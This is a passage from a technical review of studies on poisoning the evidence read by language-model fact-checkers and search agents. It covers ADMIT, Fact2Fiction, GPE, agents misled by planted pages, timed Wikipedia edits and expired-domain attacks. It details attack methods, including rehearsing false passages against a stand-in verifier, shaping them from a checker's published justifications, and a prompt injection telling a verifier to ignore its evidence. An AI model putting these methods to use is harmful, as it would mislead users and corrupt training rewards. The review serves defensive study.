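Here $\tilde{f}$ is a stand-in verifier, a language model that the attacker runs, and $\mathcal{R}$ is stand-in evidence, a few passages that contradict the verdict the attacker wants. With these, the attacker can test passages against opposing evidence before planting any.

To collect the evidence, a language model turns the claim into several short search queries. The attacker runs them on the web, cuts the results into passages of at most 50 words and keeps, by default, three that oppose the desired verdict. A language model then writes a false passage of similar length, and the stand-in verifier judges the claim using all the passages. If the verdict doesn't flip, the writing model receives the failed passage, the verdict and the opposing evidence, analyzes why the attempt failed, and tries another approach, for up to 50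 rounds. Every few rounds the attacker clears the model's record of earlier attempts, because otherwise it keeps changing a few words in the same failed draft.

Finally, the attacker puts the search queries in front of the passage. Like the question in a PoisonedRAG passage, they help the passage get retrieved, but they don't repeat the claim verbatim, which a simple filter could catch. Across three retrievers that compare embeddings, adding the queries raised the average share of planted passages that reached the top five from 82.4% to 95.7%. BM25, an older retriever that matches keywords, returned every passage that included them.

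One of the paper's examples is the false claim that Amsterdam isn't the capital of the Netherlands. A draft that flatly denied Amsterdam's status failed, as did several that invented reforms and legal rulings. The draft that worked acknowledged that Amsterdam is the constitutional capital but emphasized that the government sits in The Hague. That fact was already in the stand-in evidence, and the rehearsal revealed that it made the true evidence ambiguous.

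On 100 FEVER claims, the first draft succeeded against the stand-in for 41, and the total rose to 65 within five rounds. Each successful passage cost an average of 1.3 US cents.

By default, GPT-4o both wrote the passages and acted as the stand-in for the target, even when the target was GPT-4o itself. This seems to have made little difference. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 62% of the time when Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, did both jobs, compared with 61% when GPT-4o did them. The attacker also doesn't always need to find real evidence. On FEVER, attacks succeeded more often with opposing passages that a language model had written from memory (74%) than with passages from the web (63%), although on the health claims they succeeded less often (42% compared with 59%).

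### What the 86% measures

Wu and colleagues drew 100 claims from each of four datasets: FEVER, SciFact (scientific claims), Climate-FEVER and HealthVer (medical claims, many about COVID-19). Before the attack, the system had called half of each set supported and half refuted. The FEVER and Climate-FEVER corpora each hold 5.4 million passages, while the other two hold 5,000 to 7,000. The researchers planted one to five passages per claim, let the verifier read the top five or top ten, and tested 11 language models: five open ones, three commercial ones, and three that reason at length before answering. These settings gave 440 combinations, not counting separate trials of the four retrievers. They counted an attack as successful only if it reversed the verdict.

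The abstract reports an average success rate of 86% at a poison rate of 0.93 passages per million. The paper ties the 86% to no single setting, but the poison rate corresponds to five planted passages in FEVER's corpus, and the success rate fits the results for five planted passages when the verifier reads only five. In that setting almost no true evidence is left. The same abstract says that the attack remains robust against strong counter-evidence, which is true but refers to lower numbers:

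| What the verifier reads | Open models (%) | Reasoning models (%) | Commercial models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 planted passages, almost nothing genuine | 90 | 86 | 84 |
| 5 planted, 5 genuine | 80 | 67 | 65 |
| 1 planted, 9 genuine | 56 | 50 | 39 |
| 1 planted, 4 genuine | 50 | 48 | 37 |

The rows with five planted passages give the averages that Wu and colleagues state. The other two rows are averages over their detailed results. For five planted and five genuine passages, averaging the detailed results gives 81%, 71% and 69%, slightly higher than the stated figures. Wu and colleagues say that a single planted passage among five still succeeds more than half the time, but the average over all 11 models is 46%. They also call reasoning models more vulnerable than the other families, but open models are the most vulnerable by the paper's own averages.

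When one of ten passages was planted and the other nine were genuine, GPT-4o reversed its verdict on 44% of FEVER claims, 48% of SciFact claims, 40% of Climate-FEVER claims and 21% of HealthVer claims. With five planted passages among the ten, the rates were 63%, 82%, 67% and 59%. For a verifier that searches a large corpus and finds some true evidence, these figures are a better guide than 86%, though all the models tested now have newer successors.

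### False support and false refutation

The policy can earn reward for a false claim if the verifier wrongly supports it, and lose reward for a true claim if the verifier wrongly refutes it. Wu and colleagues count both errors together, so a success rate of 44% could in principle consist entirely of one kind.

Only 50 claims in each set of 100 can flip in a given direction, so if $s$ verdicts flip and $s$ is more than 50, at least $s - 50$ must have flipped each way. On SciFact, with five planted passages among ten, GPT-4o reversed 82 verdicts, so at least 32 of its 50 "refuted" verdicts became "supported" and at least 32 of its 50 "supported" verdicts became "refuted". On FEVER, 63 verdicts flipped, so at least 13 flipped each way.

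True claims are thus no longer nearly immune to poisoning, as they were in 2022, probably because current language models can write a coherent case against a true statement and GROVER could not. The SciFact result is also relevant to VeriScore's rule that one contradicting document is enough to stop a claim from being rated "supported". GPT-4o rated many claims supported that it had earlier refuted on genuine evidence, even though it still had five genuine passages to read. However, Wu and colleagues' instructions to the verifier don't include VeriScore's rule, so a model explicitly given that rule might be stricter.

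The scoring leaves out verdicts that changed to "not enough information". When GPT-4o read five passages per FEVER claim, this happened in 4 to 10 of every 100 cases, depending on how many passages were planted. These verdicts still matter for training, because a true claim that gets one loses its credit under a VeriScore reward, and a false claim that gets one avoids the penalty under the binary reward.

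An attack counted as successful if it reversed the system's original verdict, whether or not that verdict agreed with the dataset's label. Some successful attacks may therefore have corrected a mistake.

### Why one passage can outweigh several

Averaged over all 11 models and four datasets, one planted passage among ten won 50% of the time. It would almost never have won if the models simply counted passages. A second planted passage raised the rate to 63%, and three more raised it to 75%.

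Extra genuine passages did not help either. One planted passage was no less effective against nine genuine ones than against four, much as KGAT had gained nothing from ten sentences of evidence. The most likely explanation is that the genuine passages ranked sixth to tenth contain little about the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz note that each FEVER claim has little decisive evidence. By contrast, most attacks became far less effective in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, which added many true passages closely matched to the question. In ADMIT's tests, the genuine passages may often have included only one or two that contradicted the planted one.

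The attack's success also depends on the model's prior knowledge. Wu and colleagues sorted FEVER claims by comparing GPT-4o's verdict from memory, its verdict after reading genuine passages, and the dataset's label. The attack succeeded 52% of the time where all three agreed, 75% where memory and retrieved evidence disagreed, and 98% where all three were "not enough information". On the usual mix of claims it succeeded 63% of the time, the same rate as with five planted passages among ten. Obscure claims are therefore much easier targets, but the attack succeeded on a majority of even the best-documented claims, at least with several planted passages.

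The content of the passages explains part of this. HealthVer includes the claim that dogs or cats can spread COVID-19 to humans. The genuine evidence was a statement by the CDC, the US public health agency, that there was currently no evidence of animals playing a substantial role. When a PoisonedRAG passage suggested that pets might pass on the virus, GPT-4o's verdict still matched the CDC statement. GPT-4o changed its verdict when ADMIT's passage reported that health authorities had later announced the first documented cases. This announcement doesn't contradict the older statement but would make it out of date, so a model reconciling its sources can accept both and still reach the false conclusion.

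The same trick failed on the claim that the sea level around Tuvalu isn't rising. The planted passage described a leaked government report that corrected earlier data, but a genuine passage gave a specific tide gauge's reading of 3.9 mm a year, and others also reported that the sea was rising. The model o1-mini mentioned the leaked report but still refuted the claim.

CorruptRAG also works by calling the true evidence outdated. Wu and colleagues ran it and three other attacks under the same conditions as ADMIT. The table gives average success rates across Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o1-mini on the four datasets, with ten passages retrieved. Misinfo-QA has a language model write a false passage without testing it.

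| Attack | One planted passage (%) | Five planted passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 24 | 16 |
| Misinfo-QA | 27 | 46 |
| PoisonedRAG | 38 | 55 |
| CorruptRAG | 43 | 45 |
| ADMIT | 46 | 69 |

With a single passage, ADMIT's elaborate rehearsal gains only three points over CorruptRAG, and CorruptRAG did slightly better against GPT-4o on every dataset except FEVER. An attacker who can plant only one passage seems to need to give the model a reason to dismiss the true evidence, and a fixed template does this almost as well as a rehearsed text. ADMIT's lead is larger with five passages. Five copies of a template work little better than one, whereas five separately written accounts may look like independent confirmation. Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and colleagues credit the rehearsal with a gain of 20 to 24 points over PoisonedRAG, but the results in this table show a gain of 8 points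 with one passage and 14 with five.

A verdict can also flip even when the model's explanation rejects the planted passage. One true claim was that Florida is the only state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic, and the planted passage stated that Alabama also has an Atlantic coast. In its explanation, o1-mini wrote that only Florida borders both and that the evidence didn't support the statement about Alabama. It still returned "refuted", apparently because it had judged the planted statement instead of the claim. This example doesn't fit Wu and colleagues' statement that the explanation supported the wrong verdict in every successful attack. When the verifier is used to compute a reward, only the verdict affects the score.

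All these verifiers read only the text of each passage, without its publisher, web address or date unless the passage itself included them. An invented announcement by a health authority therefore looked just like a real one to the model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. VeriScore's judge does see the link to each search result, but no one has tested whether it would distrust an official announcement on an unfamiliar site.

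## Do more elaborate checking procedures resist poisoned evidence?

ADMIT attacked verifiers that search once and then judge. Many newer fact-checkers split a claim into smaller questions, search separately for each one and combine the answers. Their developers added these steps to improve accuracy, but the steps could also make planted evidence less effective.

### Why splitting a claim should help

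*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) illustrates the idea with a false claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A PoisonedRAG passage for this claim repeats it and adds that Connery's friends have confirmed the letter. A verifier that searches for the claim itself will probably retrieve the passage. A verifier that splits the claim into questions also searches for what kind of source first published the letter. The planted passage doesn't answer that question, so it is less likely to reach the top results, and genuine pages trace the story to Scoopertino, a website of joke news about Apple. The verifier can then reject the claim even if the planted passage has led to wrong answers on other questions.

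He and colleagues tested two fact-checkers that work roughly this way. DEFAME (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) plans its searches, runs them, summarizes the results, reasons about the claim, picks a verdict and writes a justification. If the verdict is "not enough information", it plans new searches, for up to three rounds. InFact, from the same group, writes a list of questions at the start, searches for an answer to each, and bases its verdict on the answers. InFact won a 2024 competition built on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated.

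AVeriTeC supplies each claim with its own pool of saved web pages, 823 on average, and every search returns the five closest matches from that pool. For comparison, He and colleagues built a simple checker that searches only once, using the claim itself as the query. They attacked each checker only on claims it had correctly supported or refuted beforehand, between 265 and 274 per checker, and counted an attack as successful only if it reversed the verdict. All three checkers ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which also wrote the planted passages.

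When the number of planted passages equalled 8% of a claim's pool, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 57.4% of claims against the simple checker, 42.4% against DEFAME and 45.3% against InFact. Splitting the claim therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 12 to 15 percentage points.

The protection doesn't seem to come mainly from keeping planted passages out of the search results. They made up 88% of what the simple checker retrieved and 84% of what DEFAME retrieved, a much smaller difference than the 15-point gap in attack success. InFact retrieved a smaller share, 63%, but PoisonedRAG fooled it slightly more often than it fooled DEFAME. A passage that confirms the Connery letter in general terms probably does less harm when the verifier has to answer specific questions from it.

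### An attack that splits the claim too

Fact2Fiction, designed by He and colleagues, attacks this kind of checker. Before the attack, it submits the claim to the checker and collects the verdict and the published justification. A language model then imitates the checker by dividing the claim into as many as ten questions, and plans a false answer to each. It plans the answers together so that they don't contradict one another.

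An attacker can learn from the checker's justification which evidence to overcome. One of the paper's examples is the false claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening. The checker had refuted it because the bill placed minor limits on community gardens but left people free to grow their own food. An attacker who had read this reasoning would invent restrictions on personal gardening, because that point decided the verdict. Without reading it, an attacker might simply assert that the bill restricts gardening, which the checker could accept without changing its verdict.

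The model also uses the justification to decide where to spend its budget. It gives each question $k$ a weight $w_k$ from 0 to 10 for its importance to the checker's reasoning. Out of a budget of $m$ passages, the question receives

$$m_k \approx m \cdot \frac{w_k}{\sum_s w_s},$$

rounded to a whole number. For the Food Bill, a question about whether the text bans gardening would get more passages than one about public reaction. Finally, the model predicts up to five search queries for each question, and each passage of at most 30 words opens with one of them. A PoisonedRAG passage opens with the whole claim, which is a poor match for a search about one part of it.

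The table gives success rates in %, including those of weakened versions of Fact2Fiction that each lack one component:

| Attack | DEFAME, 1% planted | DEFAME, 8% planted | InFact, 1% planted | InFact, 8% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5 | 42.4 | 35.8 | 45.3 |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4 | 63.6 | 46.0 | 59.9 |
| without answers aimed at the justification | 40.9 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 53.3 |
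| without weighting questions by importance | 34.6 | 59.6 | 33.6 | 56.9 |
| without predicted search queries | 39.4 | 49.4 | 43.4 | 47.8 |

Against the simple checker, Fact2Fiction succeeded on 43.4% of claims at the 1% poisoning rate, about the same as against DEFAME and InFact. An attacker who splits claims the same way the checker does therefore removes almost all the protection that splitting gave. At the 8% rate, the attack succeeded most often against the simple checker, at 65.7%, but this was only two percentage points higher than against DEFAME.

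The justification is most useful to an attacker with few passages. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attacker has about eight passages for up to ten questions, so the weights largely determine which questions get a passage. Without the weights, Fact2Fiction loses 7.8 points against DEFAME and 12.4 against InFact, and does no better than PoisonedRAG. Copying the split therefore gained nothing at this rate unless the attacker also knew which questions mattered. At 8%, the attacker has about 66 passages, enough to cover every question, and the weights add only three or four points.

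Using the justification to shape the false answers adds less, between 1.5 and 6.6 points. No version of the attack removes both uses of the justification, so the justification's total value is unknown. The predicted queries matter most when the attacker has many passages. Without them, the extra passages all open with the same claim and compete for the same searches, and at 8%, success drops by 14.2 points against DEFAME and 12.1 against InFact.

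An attacker can read a checker's justifications only if the checker answers outsiders. The paper's examples include the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X, which reply publicly to anyone who asks them about a claim. Developers have no reason to publish the reasoning of a verifier used inside a training run, so the rows without the justification better match that setting. An attacker might still learn something from a similar public system.

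He and colleagues tested DEFAME on 269 true and false claims, but they don't separate the true claims it came to reject from the false ones it came to support. They drew these claims from a set of 500 AVeriTeC claims, only 122 of which are labelled "supported". At the 8% rate, Fact2Fiction reversed about 171 DEFAME verdicts, so DEFAME must have come to support at least 49 false claims. Many other verdicts changed without reversing. At the 1% rate, InFact reversed its verdict on 46.0% of claims, but it returned a wrong verdict on 65.3%, including those it moved to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Some of these changes may be noise, because the models' settings made their output partly random and the results include no rerun without an attack.

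### The model matters as much as the procedure

GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model even when the team ran these tests, and Fact2Fiction succeeded less often when DEFAME ran on other models. At 1%, its success fell from 42.4% to 24.4% with Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash and to 25.5% with DeepSeek-V3. At 8%, it fell from 63.6% to about 46% with either model. He and colleagues conclude that their attack works regardless of the model, and it did beat PoisonedRAG every time. At 1%, though, its lead shrank from nine points to between three and four, and changing the model reduced the attack's success by more than splitting the claim had reduced PoisonedRAG's.

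A stronger model helps the attacker as well. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the passages and GPT-4o-mini still ran DEFAME, Fact2Fiction's success rate rose to 50.9% at a 1% poisoning rate and 70.6% at 8%.

Small differences in this paper deserve caution. PoisonedRAG's success rate against DEFAME at 1% is 33.5% in the main comparison but 25.2% in the test of attackers' models, although the settings appear to be identical. This 8.3-point gap is nearly as large as Fact2Fiction's lead in the main comparison. The 21-point lead against DEFAME at 8% is much too large to dismiss for this reason.

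DEFAME also has no way of rating its sources. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on a variety of results and on the search engine's checks of trustworthiness. In the AVeriTeC tests, a similarity search over saved pages replaced Google, so DEFAME could rely only on the variety of results. More searches can add variety, but they can also return more planted passages if an attacker has prepared for each question.

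### Four procedures with the same evidence

DEFAME and InFact search differently from the simple checker, so their results mix the effects of searching and judging. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by giving every procedure the same documents. Its benchmark has 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. The verifier receives three documents per claim and can't search for more. The experimenters replace none, one, two or all three of these documents with planted ones.

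They compared four procedures. In Direct, a language model gives a verdict in a single step. RAFTS produces one argument for the claim and one against it, then a judge compares them. SAFE checks each atomic fact separately. STEEL normally searches in several rounds, but here it assesses the evidence in stages before reaching a verdict. Each procedure ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both far more recent than the models in the Fact2Fiction tests.

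The planted documents came from four attacks. FakeGPT-style documents are fluent false articles, and PoisonedRAG-style ones argue for a chosen wrong verdict. The Adaptive Tampering Attack (ATA) takes a genuine article and changes a decisive detail, such as a date, a dose or a name. The fourth attack is a prompt injection that tells the verifier to ignore the other documents and return a chosen verdict. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy in % when one of the three documents was planted:

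| Procedure | No attack | FakeGPT-style | PoisonedRAG-style | Edited article (ATA) | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50.2 | 46.2 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| RAFTS | 51.7 | 27.3 | 14.1 | 9.2 | 22.3 |
| SAFE | 49.2 | 32.9 | 21.2 | 16.8 | 27.1 |
| STEEL | 53.9 | 44.2 | 35.9 | 32.9 | 52.5 |

A single PoisonedRAG-style document cut SAFE's accuracy from 49.2% to 21.2%, while Direct lost only 12 percentage points. On GPT-5.4, Direct also kept the highest accuracy against the other two kinds of false content, FakeGPT-style documents and edited articles. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Direct was again the most accurate against those two, but RAFTS did better against PoisonedRAG-style documents, with 43.4% to Direct's 39.3%.

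STEEL resisted prompt injection unusually well. With all three documents planted, it kept 42.8% accuracy on GPT-5.4, while Direct fell to 1.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to STEEL's stages, which can flag text that looks like an instruction and keep the raw documents away from the final decision. The stages gave no such protection against false statements, and STEEL's accuracy on GPT-5.4 was 6.3% with three edited articles.

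### What the low scores mean

Even without an attack, no procedure was right more than 53.9% of the time. The benchmark uses six labels (true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and uncertain), and accuracy counts only exact matches, so a verifier that calls a "mostly true" claim "true" scores the same as one that calls it "false". The figures therefore can't be compared directly with Fact2Fiction's success rates, which count only full reversals.

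Wang and colleagues also report a score with partial credit. They number the five labels from false (0) to true (4). If the correct label has number $o(y)$ and the verifier's label has number $o(\hat{y})$, the verifier earns

$$s(y,\hat{y}) = 1 - \frac{|o(y)-o(\hat{y})|}{4}.$$

A neighbouring label earns 0.75 and the opposite extreme earns 0. "Uncertain" earns 1 if it is correct, and confusing it with any other label earns 0.

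The choice of score changes the ranking. The next table averages the results over both models and, where a document is planted, over the three attacks that use false content. As before, one document in three is planted, and all scores are percentages.

| Procedure | Exact label, no attack | Exact label, one planted | Partial credit, no attack | Partial credit, one planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 51.5 | 41.2 | 80.8 | 70.2 |
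| RAFTS | 50.8 | 27.5 | 82.5 | 69.4 |
| SAFE | 47.7 | 25.9 | 81.7 | 63.8 |
| STEEL | 53.2 | 36.9 | 84.1 | 72.1 |

Direct, RAFTS and STEEL score nearly the same when partial credit is given. RAFTS seems to move towards the middle of the scale when its evidence conflicts, as one would expect of a procedure that always argues both sides. Running on GPT-5.4 with one edited article, it chose the exact label only 9.2% of the time but scored 61.4% with partial credit. SAFE comes last on both exact-label accuracy and partial credit.

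Wang and colleagues ran each combination once. With 638 claims, chance could move an accuracy near 50% by about four points in either direction. Many of the smaller gaps between procedures could therefore be due to chance, but SAFE's 28-point drop is far outside that range.

### Why splitting backfired here

In the Connery example, splitting the claim helps because it leads to a new search, which finds the joke website. In GPE, SAFE couldn't search and checked every fact against the same three documents, including the planted one.

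Splitting a claim also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose a true claim contains three facts and a planted document has a 20% chance of making each verdict wrong. If these chances are independent, the document changes none of the three verdicts $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the time. In practice they aren't independent, since the same document affects all three verdicts, but one wrong verdict can still change the label of the whole claim.

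The results for individual facts fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues also scored 355 parts of compound claims separately. With one PoisonedRAG-style document on GPT-5.4, SAFE gave the exact label for 50.4% of these parts and Direct for 47.9%. On whole claims, SAFE was nearly 17 points behind Direct, so most of the gap seems to arise when SAFE combines its answers. This comparison is rough because the parts come from only some of the claims.

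How much this matters for a factuality reward depends on the reward's formula. One verdict corrupted by poisoned evidence reduces a VeriScore-style reward only slightly but eliminates the binary reward. The binary reward resembles GPE's whole-claim label in this way, but it relies on a single reading of the answer, which is closer to Direct than to SAFE.

SAFE's extra steps also use more tokens. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash with genuine evidence, SAFE used about 8,400 tokens per correct verdict, compared with 2,000 for Direct. With one PoisonedRAG-style document, the figures rose to about 16,500 for SAFE and 3,300 for Direct, partly because fewer verdicts were correct.

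### Why small edits did the most damage

Edited articles were the most harmful attack on average. Across both models and all four procedures, mean accuracy without an attack was 50.8%. With one planted document, it fell to 28.3% for edited articles, 32.3% for PoisonedRAG-style documents, 38.0% for FakeGPT-style ones and 41.5% for prompt injections. When all three documents were planted, mean accuracy was again lowest for edited articles, at 9.2%.

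An edited article keeps the structure, style and apparent source of the original and changes only the detail that decides the verdict. Most of its sentences are true and agree with the other documents, so a verifier has few signs of a fake to detect. For example, an article about a drug recall can give the wrong date without anything else in it looking suspicious. A document written from scratch to argue for a conclusion also needs invented context, which gives the verifier more chances to detect the fake. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but they didn't test which of these features caused the damage.

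Direct on GPT-5.4 was an exception to this pattern. It did slightly worse with one PoisonedRAG-style document than with one edited article, and with three planted documents it did best when they were edited articles.

In the benchmark, GPE's experimenters can replace a genuine document with an altered one, but an outside attacker on the web can usually only publish an altered copy. The original stays online, and a search may return both. Even so, leaving the originals in place barely protected the verifier in Abdelnabi and Fritz's tests.

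### Agents that keep searching

GPE shows what happens when a verifier can't search for more evidence. Experiments on search agents, which choose their own queries and decide which pages to read, show how much it helps to keep searching. None of the following studies tested a fact-checker, so their numbers are only a rough guide to how fact-checkers would perform.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, asked agents for product recommendations after planting pages that praised invented brands. With both models tested, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, an agent that could search for up to ten rounds recommended the invented brands less often than a system that searched once, read the top pages and had to answer. This held when they counted only the questions for which both had seen a planted page, so the agent's advantage didn't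 come only from avoiding such pages.

But the agents were not clearly better at recognizing that the evidence was unreliable. Perhaps the extra searches just gave them more genuine products to recommend. Across ten models with an ordinary prompt, the agents made a targeted check and read new independent evidence in only about 2% of cases where they had seen a planted page. Recent models were still vulnerable. When the planted pages included apparent certifications, test reports and user feedback, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended an invented brand in 51.6% of exposed cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.8%. An invented brand is an especially obscure subject, since no genuine page exists to contradict claims about it.

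Agents that write long research reports are also easy to mislead. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave such agents a single document supporting a false conclusion. On average, 54.7% of the reports adopted the conclusion, compared with none without the document. Adding more documents had no consistent effect.

The same models could spot the falsehood when asked directly. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading, including the three that later ran the open-source agents. This is some reason for optimism, because a verifier's task is closer to this direct check than to writing a report. However, the five models searched a web that did not contain the false documents. When Zhu and colleagues had an agent check the finished reports claim by claim against the poisoned evidence, it removed some but not all of the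 false conclusions.

An agent may also stop searching too soon. *DRNOISE*, a 2026 benchmark, adds one plausible document that directly states a wrong answer, while the right answer has to be worked out from scattered records. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points across four agents, and those that adopted the false answer tended to search less and read fewer of the records. DEFAME's design carries a similar risk because it searches again only when it lacks enough information for a verdict. A planted passage that answers the question clearly can end the search before DEFAME finds the evidence against it.

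### Putting the poison rates on one scale

The poison rates in these papers range from less than one in a million to 100%, mostly because the researchers divide by different totals. Wu and colleagues divide the number of planted passages by the size of the whole corpus, so ADMIT's five passages among FEVER's 5.4 million give a rate of 0.93 per million. The study by He and colleagues divides by the pool of documents for a single claim, so a 1% rate means about eight of roughly 823 documents. Wang and colleagues divide by the three documents that the verifier reads, so their lowest rate above zero is 33%, or one document.

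Fact2Fiction's 1% is therefore more than 10,000 times ADMIT's rate but corresponds to only about three more planted texts per claim. The same eight passages in FEVER's corpus would make a rate of about 1.5 per million, and ADMIT's five in an AVeriTeC pool would make 0.6%. The table adds the share of planted text in what each verifier retrieved or read:

| Test | Stated poison rate | Planted texts per claim | Planted share of the evidence |
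|---|---|---|---|
| ADMIT on FEVER, five passages read | 0.93 per million | 5 | nearly all |
| Fact2Fiction against InFact | 1% | about 8 | 25% |
| Fact2Fiction against DEFAME | 1% | about 8 | 65% |
| Fact2Fiction against DEFAME | 8% | about 66 | 95% |
| GPE, one document replaced | 33% | 1 | 33% |

The planted share of the evidence is the most useful basis for comparing the tests, and the number of planted texts reflects the attacker's effort better than any of the stated rates. At a stated rate of 1%, InFact and DEFAME faced the same number of planted passages, but these made up a much smaller share of InFact's evidence, probably because InFact runs more searches. Even so, Fact2Fiction reversed slightly more of InFact's verdicts (46.0%) than of DEFAME's (42.4%).

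Three of the tests used roughly similar shares of planted evidence. Fact2Fiction reversed 46% of InFact's verdicts with a quarter of the evidence planted, and ADMIT averaged 46% with one passage in five. In GPE, one PoisonedRAG-style document in three lowered average accuracy from 50.8% to 32.3%, a loss of over a third of the correct verdicts. The tests used different claims, models and scoring rules, so the matching 46% figures are a coincidence. In all three, however, the verifier made many errors even though most of its evidence was genuine.

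## Can an attacker get false pages into the evidence on the open web?

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the text in the corpus themselves, but a real attacker has to get it there from outside. How hard that is depends on whether the verifier reads a snapshot of Wikipedia, a set of saved pages or live search results.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a false founding year for Nvidia would probably not last long on the live site. If Wikipedia copied the article into a snapshot before the correction, the false year would stay in that snapshot permanently. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated how often an attacker could arrange this. They studied training data, but developers also use such snapshots as evidence corpora.

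At the time of the study, Wikipedia made a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs divided the articles among themselves and copied them in a fixed order, which took nearly a day. They worked at almost the same speed each time, so the timing of one snapshot shows when the next will reach a given article. If a snapshot starts at time $t_0$ and reaches article $i$ at time $t_i$, then

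$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}),$$

where "prev" marks the times from the previous snapshot. Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, publishes the starting times. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the time for each article from the public edit history, by comparing the edits that made it into the snapshot with those that came slightly too late. Most of their predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the reconstructed time, which could itself be off by up to 27 minutes on average.

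They then measured how long bad edits survive, using 18 months of edits up to June 2022. About half of the reversals came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour. A false edit can miss the snapshot in two ways: an editor may undo it before the copying program arrives, or the attacker may make it after the program has passed. If the attacker edits each article at an offset $a$ from its predicted time $\hat t_i$, the share of edits that end up in the snapshot is at least

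$$\mathcal{A}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \big(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i + a;\, t_i^{\text{high}})\big)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\hat t_i + a \le t_i^{\text{low}}\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of articles, and $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$ are the earliest and latest times at which the program could have copied article $i$. The term $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that an editor undoes the change before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The indicator equals 1 if the edit came by $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and 0 otherwise. The best choice of $a$ gives 0.065, hence the estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

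This is far below 32% because the formula counts every doubtful case against the attacker. It also allows only one attempt per article. But the team chose the best $a$ with hindsight and ignored the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone from changing thousands of articles. Those limits would hardly hinder someone who wanted to change a single founding year. The researchers considered it unethical to make malicious edits, so they based the estimate entirely on the public record.

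That record of reversals can't include false edits that no editor noticed. A date changed from 1993 to 1995 is harder to spot than an obscenity. In an article that few people read, it might survive for months, and the attacker then wouldn't need to time the edit carefully.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a given page will be copied.

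An attacker who edits an article can change or delete the true sentence, which someone who only adds pages can't do. The attacker could also use Abdelnabi and Fritz's method of garbling true sentences for the few minutes that matter. But the attacker must act before the snapshot is taken, without knowing which of the year's roughly 24 snapshots a developer will pick. Other articles may still give the correct year.

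False claims can enter Wikipedia more slowly through its references. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, Wikipedia contributors steadily cited websites from Pravda, a pro-Russian network, as sources. An editor who adds such a reference in good faith helps the attacker, and the claim may then appear in successive snapshots.

### Pages saved in advance

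When a developer saves web pages for later use, an attacker's page must be among the search results when the developer collects them. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected their pages before training, so a page that went online after that collection could not have affected their verifier.

The protection is weaker when a developer stores only a list of addresses and others download the pages later. Carlini and colleagues call the attack this allows *split-view poisoning*, because the people who compiled the list saw a different page from the one later users download. The simplest way to carry it out is to buy an expired domain name.

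Carlini and colleagues measured this on ten image datasets, most of them with captions. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each. Older datasets were more exposed, but even COYO-700M, a collection of about 747 million images, was vulnerable on the day of its release. Its makers had spent nearly a year gathering the image addresses, and by then 0.1% of the images were on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000. Carlini's team bought a few domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

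The low price is for an attacker who doesn't care which 0.01% of the data they control. Someone who wants a particular verdict on a claim needs a page that the verifier will retrieve for it, and the saved results for most claims probably include no expired domain. The image figures therefore show that saved lists of addresses are insecure, but they are little help in estimating the cost of changing one verdict.

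An attacker doesn't need to own a domain when a site accepts contributions from the public, as forums and blogging platforms do. The false page benefits from the site's standing with search engines, and a developer who blocks the whole site also loses genuine evidence. In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Southern (2026) reports that researchers tested this approach by posting about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly failed. A developer who collected pages about the invented concept that week could easily have included the posts.

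### Competing for a place in live search

To influence a verifier like VeriScore, an attacker needs Google to index the planted page, rank it in the top ten for the claim, and display a snippet that contains the falsehood. PoisonedRAG and similar attacks test only a rough equivalent of the ranking step, because the retrievers they target mostly compare a passage's wording and meaning with the query.

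Attackers can easily fool such retrievers even without copying the query. For *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, the same training algorithm that the factuality teams use, to train small language models to write false documents that rank highly. The reward rises as a document approaches or overtakes the genuine top result and as its facts diverge from that result's. It falls if the document repeats too much of the query.

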